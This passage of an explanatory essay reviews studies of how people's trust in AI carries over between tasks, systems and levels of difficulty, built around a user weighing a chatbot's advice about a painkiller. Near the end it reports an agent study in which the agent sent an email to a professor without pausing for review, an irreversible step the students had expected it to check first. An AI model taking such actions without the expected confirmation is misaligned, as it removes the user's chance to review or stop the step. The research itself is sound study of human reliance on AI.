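The effect on behaviour was probably smaller still. Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues' estimates imply that a 5-point rise in the AI's perceived accuracy would raise the chance of handing it a question from 50% to about 52%.

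Two features of the experiment probably made carry-over stronger than it is in everyday use. First, participants saw the correct answer after every trial, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn much less without such feedback. Second, the AI was right only 30% of the time about whether a sentence was grammatical, which is worse than random guessing. People who use a chatbot that gets one film date in fifty wrong have much less distrust to carry over.

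### How much carry-over would be reasonable?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality. They assume that a rational person starts afresh on each unrelated task, so the AI's record on grammar should not affect expectations about trips. By the carry-over formula, that is correct only if AI systems do not differ in overall quality. But they do differ, and participants knew they were dealing with the same AI throughout. An assistant that fails at grammar seven times out of ten may well be poor at other tasks too.

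Epoch AI's comparisons of benchmark scores suggest that the right share to carry over for real systems is well above zero. The participants' share was between 0.18, on the assumption above, and the headline 0.3, so they may have carried over too little rather than too much. The comparison is loose because the formula uses log odds and the experiment uses percentages. A person who started afresh on each task would have done well in this experiment, because the researchers chose the three accuracy levels separately, but participants had no way of knowing that.

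An ideal learner would also change the share with experience. Someone who has seen the AI get 30% of grammar questions right and then 90% of picture questions has learned that its accuracy varies greatly between tasks, so the second task should influence the third less than the first influenced the second. The analysis pools both steps, so it does not show whether participants learned this. This may be the most useful thing Ruth can learn from everyday errors. If she notices that the chatbot writes excellent emails but miscounts lists, she has evidence that doing one task well does not mean it will do another well.

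### When failure in one task reduces use in another

The same research group had earlier used *choice independence*, a principle from rational choice theory, to study carry-over. It holds that if a person prefers X to Y, adding the same irrelevant possibility to both should not change the preference. The principle implies that people should ignore how an AI system performs on one task when deciding whether to use it for an unrelated one.

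Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people two independent prediction tasks and an AI that predicted better than they did. The AI made the best possible predictions in both tasks for some participants, and a systematic error in one task for others. The error also reduced people's trust in the AI's predictions for the other task, and they delegated fewer of those predictions to it. This made their predictions less accurate, because the AI was still better than they were at that task.

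*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) looked for the same pattern in more ordinary work. Bilingual writers composed two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with an AI writing assistant. Language models often write better English than Spanish. Writers who began with the Spanish assistant then used the English one less. The study also found moderate evidence that writers who began in English used the Spanish assistant more.

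Practice and tiredness are unlikely to explain this result, because either should have changed the use of the second assistant in the same direction whichever language came first. The writers seem to have judged the assistant by its earlier performance, but this made no measurable difference to the quality of their work. In a second experiment, people read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. They gave about as much whichever language the writers had used first. The harm from carry-over depends on how much a person needs the AI for the second task, and these writers could manage without it.

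In both experiments, after the AI performed poorly, participants used it less even where it was still good. If Ruth reacts this way, a wrong film date may stop her from using the chatbot for tasks it does well, such as shortening a letter. For the painkiller, she needs to check the chatbot's answer more than she needs to use the chatbot less. Neither experiment let participants check the AI's work, so neither shows whether the doubt they carried over would have led them to check it or only to do without the AI.

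### From one AI to another

People may also judge one AI by the failures of another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

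Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference* and think it happens because people tend to see algorithms as all alike. In one experiment, they told some participants that different states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. For these participants, the gap between algorithm and person almost disappeared (4.6 and 4.5). The gap also disappeared when a human official would make the final decision. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the information about contractors should not have mattered.

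Participants adjusted how strongly they generalised once they were told how different the systems were. This was reasonable, because one system's failure is weaker evidence about another when the two have less in common. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict how strongly they generalised. General knowledge of AI may be less useful here than knowing how the two systems are related. That is often hard to find out with chatbots, since products with different names may run on the same model and versions of one product may run on different models.

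Every participant in the experiments described here read about a failure, so the results show that people expect more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the story raised either expectation. The stories were also about serious failures, such as a state wrongly accusing thousands of residents of fraud. A smaller error, such as a wrong film date, seems unlikely to make anyone doubt the software that calculates disability benefits.

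*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found a similar pattern in moral judgements. Participants read about an office assistant who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. When the assistant was a chatbot, their ratings of how immorally it would act rose by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of chatbot assistants in general rose by 1.2 points, so about three fifths of the change carried over to the group. When the assistant was human, the ratings rose by 2.6 points for that assistant and by 0.8 for human assistants in general, about a third as much.

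In that experiment, the two groups' ratings rose by amounts that did not differ significantly. A difference appeared in a second experiment, where the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still damaged the reputation of AIs in general, while one person's misconduct did not damage the reputation of humanity. But sabotage reflects on an assistant's character, unlike a wrong film date, so one AI's misconduct could well make people distrust the morals of all AIs without making them doubt the facts AIs give.

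Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues that measured people's willingness to use other systems, rather than their moral opinions. People worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed badly, they were less willing to use the others, even though the others were unrelated to it.

Judging one AI assistant by another can make people too cautious or not cautious enough. In the EBU's test of answers about the news, Gemini had significant problems more than twice as often as the other three assistants, so experience with Gemini would have been a poor guide to the others, and vice versa.

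### Has anyone tested Gell-Mann amnesia?

A newspaper reader with Gell-Mann amnesia carries no distrust from one article to the next. Michael Crichton introduced the idea in a 2002 talk, *Why Speculate?*, as an observation about newspapers, but he had no data. He contrasted it with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, under which a court may extend its distrust of one false statement to everything the witness says.

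A researcher could test this idea by letting people catch an AI's errors in a subject they know, asking them to use it in one they don't, and comparing how much they rely on it with how much people who had seen no errors do. Pareek and colleagues came close to this. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap!*, people in their experiment classified familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI's help. They judged how far to trust it on the unfamiliar items by how well it had done on the familiar ones, which is the opposite of amnesia.

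In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the effect of an error depended on where it occurred. When the AI erred in a field that suited human experts, people relied on it more in the field that suited the AI. Crichton's reader only forgets an error, but here the error increased people's reliance. This was justified, because the AI was better than they were in that field. They may have concluded that they and the AI had different strengths. The same reasoning could mislead Ruth about her painkiller. She knows about films and the chatbot evidently doesn't, so she might infer that it knows about medicines.

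These results count against a strong version of Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people never apply what they have learned from an AI's errors in one field to another. They do not rule out a weaker version, in which people forget what they learned over time. In the three-task experiment, participants did all the tasks in one sitting, and the researchers asked them after every trial how accurate they thought the AI was. Nobody asks Ruth to rate the chatbot's accuracy after she uses it, and a month passes before she needs to know about the painkiller.

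Forgetting is only one reason why a person might behave like Crichton's reader. A newspaper reader may remember the errors but reasonably assume that a different journalist wrote the next story, or conclude only that the paper is bad at physics. A chatbot user has less reason to make the first assumption because the same model usually writes every answer. A researcher could test for forgetting by reminding some participants of the earlier error just before the unfamiliar question. If the reminder alone made them more careful, they had forgotten the error, and if it made no difference, they had probably never thought it relevant. None of the experiments described here included such a reminder.

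### From a fuel light to the brakes

No experiment described here followed people from a trivial error to a decision with serious consequences. The students in the smart-home study had nothing to lose if the lights were wrong. The participants who did three tasks could earn a bonus of at most £3, and the tasks did not differ in how much a mistake mattered. The studies of government algorithms began with serious failures, and people were then asked about equally serious decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), in which students gave an AI agent five tasks, does vary the stakes, but it counts sending an email to a professor as a moderate-stakes task.

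The study of an imaginary rental car comes closest to answering this question. Participants rated their trust in both the fuel light, whose failure would be a nuisance, and the brakes, whose failure could kill. But they only filled in a questionnaire, and never had to decide whether to drive the car or have the brakes inspected first.

Even if a wrong film date did make Ruth trust the chatbot a little less about the painkiller, she should already have planned to call the pharmacist. Her safety then depends more on whether she acts on the doubt she already has than on how much doubt she carries over from films.

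## Do failures on easy tasks mislead people about hard ones?

A film's release date is one of the simplest things a person can look up. When the chatbot gets one wrong, Ruth may conclude that it certainly can't advise her on medicines. This reasoning usually works for people, but it is less reliable for AI systems, which often fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. Researchers call this pattern *jagged capability*.

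Users are especially likely to see failures on easy tasks, because those are the ones they can most often catch unaided.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", which computer scientists call Moravec's paradox. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment with management consultants. AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar (Gans, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, 2026).

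A list of easy things that AI can't do may soon be out of date, because some of these failures are fixed quickly. Mollick recalled that counting the letters in "strawberry" stopped being a problem once reasoning models came out. Other failures last longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while AI agents' scores on software tests have risen sharply.

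People tend to find a task hard when it takes years of training or a lot of memory. Language models have different weaknesses. For example, a model may define "metaphor" correctly but fail to pick out the metaphors in a text, a task that anyone who understood the definition would find easy. A 2025 paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), calls this "potemkin understanding". Knowing the subject of a task doesn't help people much in predicting whether a model can do it, either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks that used the same data, so success at one didn't show that a model could do another.

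*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) found that a common explanation for AI's weaknesses, rarity in the training data, is incomplete. The researchers trained a network on a task that depended on working out a sum and deciding which category it fell into. They could read the sum from the network's inner workings in 97–98% of cases, but when the sum was close to a cut-off, the network still often chose the wrong category, a step that would be trivial for a person who had worked out the sum. Some weaknesses differed even between networks trained on identical data.

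Still, how hard people find a task sometimes indicates how well AI will do it. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately on questions that human experts rated as easier. The experts' ratings were also a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. So how far Ruth goes wrong by judging AI as she would a person depends on the task and the model.

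### What an easy mistake reveals about a person

Suppose Ruth thinks her pharmacy's new pharmacist is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong pharmacist gets 1% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. A weak one gets 10% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones wrong. A mistake on an easy question is therefore ten times as likely to have come from a weak pharmacist as from a strong one, while a mistake on a hard question is only twice as likely.

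Now suppose she is also unsure whether a chatbot is strong or weak, but its errors don't depend on how difficult people find the question. A strong chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and a weak one gets 20% wrong, whether the questions are easy or hard.

| What Ruth sees | Chance that the pharmacist is strong | Chance that the chatbot is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 9% | 33% |
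| Wrong answer to a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 52% | 53% |
| Right answer to a hard question | 75% | 53% |

Ruth learns most about the pharmacist from failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. With this chatbot, she learns little from a right answer and a lot from a wrong one, and the task's difficulty doesn't change how much. If she judges the chatbot as she would a pharmacist, the wrong film date will make her far too pessimistic, and seeing it solve something hard will make her too optimistic.

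Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. They don't insist that it is a mistake at first. Someone who knows almost nothing about how an AI system works may do well to start from what they know about people, because learning about each task separately takes much longer.

### When an aid misses the obvious

Seeing an automated aid fail on easy tasks can make people rely on it too little on harder ones. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with the help of such an aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. This was a mistake, because their aid was reliable on the difficult trials.

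The second study compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that also erred on easy trials. It also varied whether the errors were missed targets or false alarms, which had similar effects. Easy errors again made people rely less on the aid when the task was hard. These participants also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall.

Participants could probably see the easy targets, so they knew when the aid had missed one. They needed the aid most on difficult trials, where they were less able to judge it. Ruth is in a similar position if the chatbot gets a film date wrong and this puts her off asking it to explain a pension letter she can't easily understand alone.

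### Expecting AI to find the same problems hard

Dreyfuss and Raux tested human projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the same problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right, more than the average person. It failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would fail on it.

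The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results accurately. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. As problems got harder, these estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. People therefore expected ChatGPT to find the same problems hard that humans do, but to struggle with them less than a person would.

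In the next part of the experiment, which is closer to Ruth's case, participants estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve one of the hardest problems. They then saw its answer to a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, according to the researchers' statistical model. A success on a hard problem raised them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

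So easy failures did mislead people about hard problems, but hard successes seem to have misled them more. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is possibly because people also generalise directly between problems that look alike. Every estimate concerned a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem would count both as a sign of ability and as a similar case. An easy failure would count for less because it came from a different sort of problem.

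In everyday use, the effect of hard successes may be even stronger, because people often can't tell whether a hard answer is right. If Ruth counts a fluent explanation of how two medicines interact as a success on a hard task, it could raise her trust more than a correct film date would, even if the explanation is wrong. The experiment avoided this problem by telling participants whether each answer was correct.

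### All or nothing

To see how projection affects the use of AI, Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose between an AI and a randomly chosen person for 60 math problems. Half were at grade-school level, where people got 78% right and the AI got 66%. The rest were at high-school level, where people got 23% right and the AI still got 66%. After each choice, participants saw whether the answer was correct. At the end, they made a final choice of who would do ten more problems of each kind.

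The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

| Who does the problems | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI does all of them | 13.2 |
| People do all of them | 10.1 |

Some participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answers. Others used a "black box", which the instructions described in non-human terms. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem and 55% chose the best plan. With the black box, 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best plan. Making the AI seem less like a person apparently helped people accept that it could be worse at easy problems and better at hard ones.

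Using the AI for everything lost participants only about one right answer in 20 here, while rejecting it entirely would have lost them about four. Rejection is also the longest-lasting mistake in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, because someone who never uses the AI, like Omar after his wrong train time, sees no results that could change their mind. The model also implies that people who always assume that tasks harder for humans are harder for AI will never divide the work between themselves and the AI. If they see it beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it must beat them at easy ones too.

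Most participants did divide the work, so projection either was partial or gave way to experience. The evidence that the black box led to better choices is also limited, as it comes from only 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box reduced the share who gave the AI all the work but didn't lead more people to choose the best plan. The researchers attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people would find harder, so the researchers labelled the school levels clearly in the second round.

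### Strange answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey picks its replies from a stock of answers that people have already checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person would be far less likely to make the second mistake.

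The researchers collected pairs of real exchanges in which parents had asked the same question and received equally useless answers. Other parents rated how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in the same way. Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the rest saw strange ones.

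| | Understandable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Participants' trust also fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. Dewey's matching doesn't measure similarity as people do, so a strange answer is weaker evidence of Dewey's general quality than it would be of a person's. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents passed up good advice because its mistakes looked strange.

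The difference in later use is less certain than the difference in choice of link, because it amounts to about 15 people against 6. The experiment also varied how human the mistakes seemed, not how easy the questions were. Unlike Dewey, Ruth's chatbot composes its own answers. If it gives a bizarre reply, the same fault might also affect its facts, so more distrust could be justified.

### How one answer changes beliefs about another

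Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan covered many subjects besides school mathematics in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They studied what they call the *human generalization function*, which is how seeing one answer from a model changes people's beliefs about its other answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

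For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, which fits the weak carry-over between unrelated tasks in other experiments. To find more pairs where they did, the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when an answer would change people's minds, and concentrated on those pairs. BERT became reasonably good at this, and it predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

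Some of BERT's predictions match the table about the pharmacist. It predicted that people would probably revise their belief about a model's answer to a complex chemistry question if the model got a basic question about colour wrong, but probably not if it got the colour question right.

### How a better model can do more harm

If people decide when to use a model by generalising in this way, a model that answers more questions correctly can leave them worse off. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one does only arithmetic, but does it perfectly. The stronger one does arithmetic and multivariable calculus perfectly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

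Suppose Omar has 100 problems to solve for work: 60 in arithmetic, 20 in single-variable calculus and 20 in multivariable calculus. He tries a weaker and a stronger AI model on some arithmetic and one multivariable problem. The weaker model fails the multivariable problem, so he uses it only for arithmetic and gets 60 right answers. The stronger model solves it, so he assumes that it can also do the easier single-variable calculus and gives it all 100 problems. He gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Each right answer saves him £1.

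| Cost of each wrong answer | Weaker model | Stronger model, used for everything | Stronger model, used only where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.10 | £60 | £78 | £80 |
| £1 | £60 | £60 | £80 |
| £10 | £60 | −£120 | £80 |

*Omar's total gain or loss.*

The stronger model answers every question that the weaker one does and 20 more, yet Omar is better off with the weaker one once a wrong answer costs more than £1. The low-stakes row doesn't show this problem, because he still gains from overusing the stronger model when mistakes are cheap. If he forms his habits on low-stakes tasks and keeps them for high-stakes ones, he will discover the problem only after his mistakes have become expensive.

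Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight real models, including the strongest, GPT-4. They scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers, and gave more weight to wrong answers as the stakes rose. For a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure that it is right, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, scored worst (0.466). GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392) when the user had to be at least 99% sure.

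This is weaker evidence than Omar's example may suggest. The gap at the 99% level is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The test used BERT's predictions instead of real people's beliefs, and they covered beliefs after a single answer rather than after weeks of use. At the 99% level, nearly all of the score's weight falls on wrong answers, so it measures how wary people would be of a model's mistakes, not how many it makes. GPT-4 could do worst on this measure and still cause the least harm because it made fewer mistakes.

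AI companies have since replaced all eight models with much better ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models. The outcome is hard to predict. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which reduces the harm from trusting them too much. But they also succeed at much harder tasks, and people who assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do will take this as evidence that it can be trusted with easy ones.

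### An experiment in which easy errors hardly mattered

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others.

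Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew a new diagram correctly. Each bid was the most the participant would pay. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, a person who cares only about average winnings should bid $0.50 multiplied by their estimate of the tool's chance of success, or $0.25 if they think it will succeed half the time.

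| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate that participants saw | Mean bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, but the success rate implied by the bids fell by only 12 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the observed rate fell by 40. The bids probably understate how often participants expected the tool to succeed, since participants had to write their own instructions for it and may have disliked the risk of losing money. Those factors would explain why bids were low in every row better than they explain why bids differed so little between rows.

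Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy tasks and those who saw errors on hard ones. The mean bid was $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Allowing for chance, easy-task errors could have lowered bids by up to about 3 cents more than hard-task errors, which is as much as two extra errors did.

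Participants who saw easy errors also became less convinced than those who saw hard errors that AI would improve their performance. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This bidding result comes from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, easy failures may most mislead the people who know least about AI.

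### Why the results differ

The diagrams may not have differed enough in difficulty. In the mathematics experiment, about 8% of people failed the easy problems and about 80% failed the hard ones. A seven-box diagram takes longer to draw than a three-box one, but most adults could copy either. Failing at the simpler one therefore reveals less about anyone's ability, so participants had less to project onto the AI.

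Real money is a less convincing explanation, because participants in the mathematics experiments also earned more for accurate predictions and good choices, and they still assumed that tasks hard for people would be hard for AI. But people can believe a tool is worse without paying less to use it, which is a familiar gap between trust and reliance. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy tasks affected an opinion about AI without clearly affecting the bids.

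The most interesting difference is that participants could see the pattern more easily in the diagram experiment than in the mathematics experiment on beliefs. In the diagram experiment, they watched ten attempts in order of difficulty, with all the errors at one end, then read a summary of the results. In the mathematics experiment, they saw a single answer before revising their estimate and had to guess the rest. Participants in the diagram experiment could therefore learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams without drawing any conclusion about its general ability. If so, they may have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. The main comparison averages each person's bids over both kinds, so it doesn't show whether people learned the pattern or ignored it.

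Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reactions depend on *alignment*, which is how well the AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches what the user expected, and *clarity*, which is how sure the user is of that pattern. A calculator does sums perfectly and can't hold a conversation, which is very unlike a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. On this view, failures on easy tasks needn't mislead anyone who can see where they occur. Alignment still helps, because users need fewer examples to learn a pattern they already expect.

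The diagram experiment doesn't test this proposal, because the pattern was about equally clear in every group. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing it with a tool whose errors either occur at random or depend on something users hardly notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect these errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

Chatbots are closer to the unclear case than to the calculator. Gans points out that a chatbot can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one, sometimes because of a small change in wording. Ruth also sees its errors one at a time, weeks apart and mixed in with other tasks, and nobody summarizes them for her. After one wrong film date, she can't tell whether the chatbot is bad at dates, at recent events or at that particular wording. The simplest way for her to guess where else it will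 fail is to go by what a person would find easy.

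## Are people more careful with AI when the stakes are high?

Ruth may be careful about the painkiller simply because it is medicine. But when the stakes are high, people report being more careful with AI than they are in experiments or in court.

### What people say

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

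These figures don't measure the effect of experience alone. About a third of the users had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, so some of the 49% may have had no reason to change their minds. Some of the 31% lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

A quarter of respondents described checking more when a mistake would have worse consequences. Only 11% described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation. One person trusted the AI 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Both figures come partly from open-ended answers, so they probably leave out people who do these things but didn't mention them.

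The person who gave those percentages was confusing the chance that an answer is wrong with the error rate Ruth can accept, the threshold *c*/*L*. Only the acceptable error rate changes with the stakes. "I trust it less when it matters" may just be a loose way of saying "I check it more when it matters", which is sensible, although it lets many everyday errors go unnoticed.

When asked about checking in general, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. Checking appears less common in other surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which only 27% of German users regularly verified it. Some of their own participants claimed to check everything but accepted the AI's summaries uncritically. They may have been answering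 honestly, because a summary doesn't look like a set of claims that could each be wrong, and they may never have thought to check it.

### An invented disease

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested what people do when mistakes have worse consequences. Participants looked at "X-rays" of imaginary creatures built from blocks and decided which creatures had a made-up disease, defined as having at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right about 28 of them.

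In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a bonus of £1.50 that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and participants expected a bonus of £4.50 that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappear if it fell to 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

People in the high-stakes group took longer than those in the low-stakes group, as Johnson had predicted. But contrary to Johnson's other predictions, they were no more accurate, trusted the AI just as much, and followed more of its wrong advice. When the AI contradicted an answer that participants had got right on their own, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the high-stakes group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

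The high-stakes group had more reason to correct the AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time. Under the stated rules, that would have earned two thirds of the bonus in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Participants could have known roughly how accurate the AI was, because they had seen the right answers to 20 practice images and the AI had got six of them wrong.

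Taking longer to decide seems to have helped participants resist wrong advice when the stakes were low, but neither helped nor hurt when they were high. In the low-stakes group, when participants took one standard deviation longer than average, their odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice were about three times as high. In the high-stakes group, the odds barely changed (3.09 × 0.32, or about 1). Johnson describes high-stakes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

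The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. Johnson analysed only 52 people, and the greater acceptance of wrong advice was the only significant difference in performance between the groups. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the stakes may have felt much the same to everyone. Participants also had little reason to believe that a creature made of blocks would die, and £3 is not much to lose.

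### A larger experiment with ten-cent stakes

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that money made people only slightly more careful. Over five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI, but the researchers had picked questions it nearly always got wrong.

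In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so it made sense to answer only if they were at least 50% sure. The table shows the results for 843 people in one of these experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
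| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still gave wrong answers to about three quarters of the questions. Under the payment rule, which deducted nothing for saying "I don't know", those with access to the AI would have lost about 36 cents on average and those without it about 3 cents.

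Results were similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages. Offering money in this case raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, still about half the share people achieved without AI.

Higher stakes changed people's behaviour more than their confidence. In an experiment that measured both, participants who could consult the AI did so less when money was at stake, but their average confidence in their answers was 74 out of 100, compared with 76 when it wasn't. Johnson's two groups also gave the AI the same median trust rating. The person who reported trusting AI less when an answer had to be correct may have been describing a change in behaviour, or a change that happens only when the stakes are much higher than a few cents or pounds.

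Higher stakes made people more careful in the film study but less careful in Johnson's, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. In most of the film experiments, people could avoid bad advice by not asking for it, while Johnson's participants saw a recommendation for every image and had to give a diagnosis. That can't be the whole explanation, because money also helped when the film advice appeared automatically. Johnson's result could also be a fluke. The film study is the better guide because it had sixty times as many participants overall and found the same pattern in three separate experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

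Even the more relevant study leaves out much of Ruth's situation. Participants never learned whether the AI's answers were right, so they couldn't learn from its errors. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so they can show that people with money at stake relied less on the AI, but not whether those people verified its answers or only guessed more. People risking 60 cents may also behave differently from people whose mistake could put someone in hospital.

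### Actions that can't be undone

People may react more to whether they could undo a mistake than to how bad it would be. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen looked at both by giving 20 computer science students five tasks to hand to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send emails by itself. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent, how much they wanted it to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result.

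| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Find the right version of a graded assignment | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

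*Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.*

The email to the professor lowered trust more than the assignment did, although handing in the wrong file could hurt a student's grade. The agent only named the file, so the student could still open it before submitting it, but an email can't be taken back once it reaches a professor. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking. One of them admitted telling it to send the email, but had still expected it to pause for a review first.

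Students' wish to check results did not differ significantly between tasks, and it was slightly weaker for the high-stakes assignment than for the payment deadline. With only 20 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In a final questionnaire, students agreed that the agent was better suited to low-stakes than to high-stakes work (4.05 out of 5), but they apparently did not apply this general opinion to the assignment.

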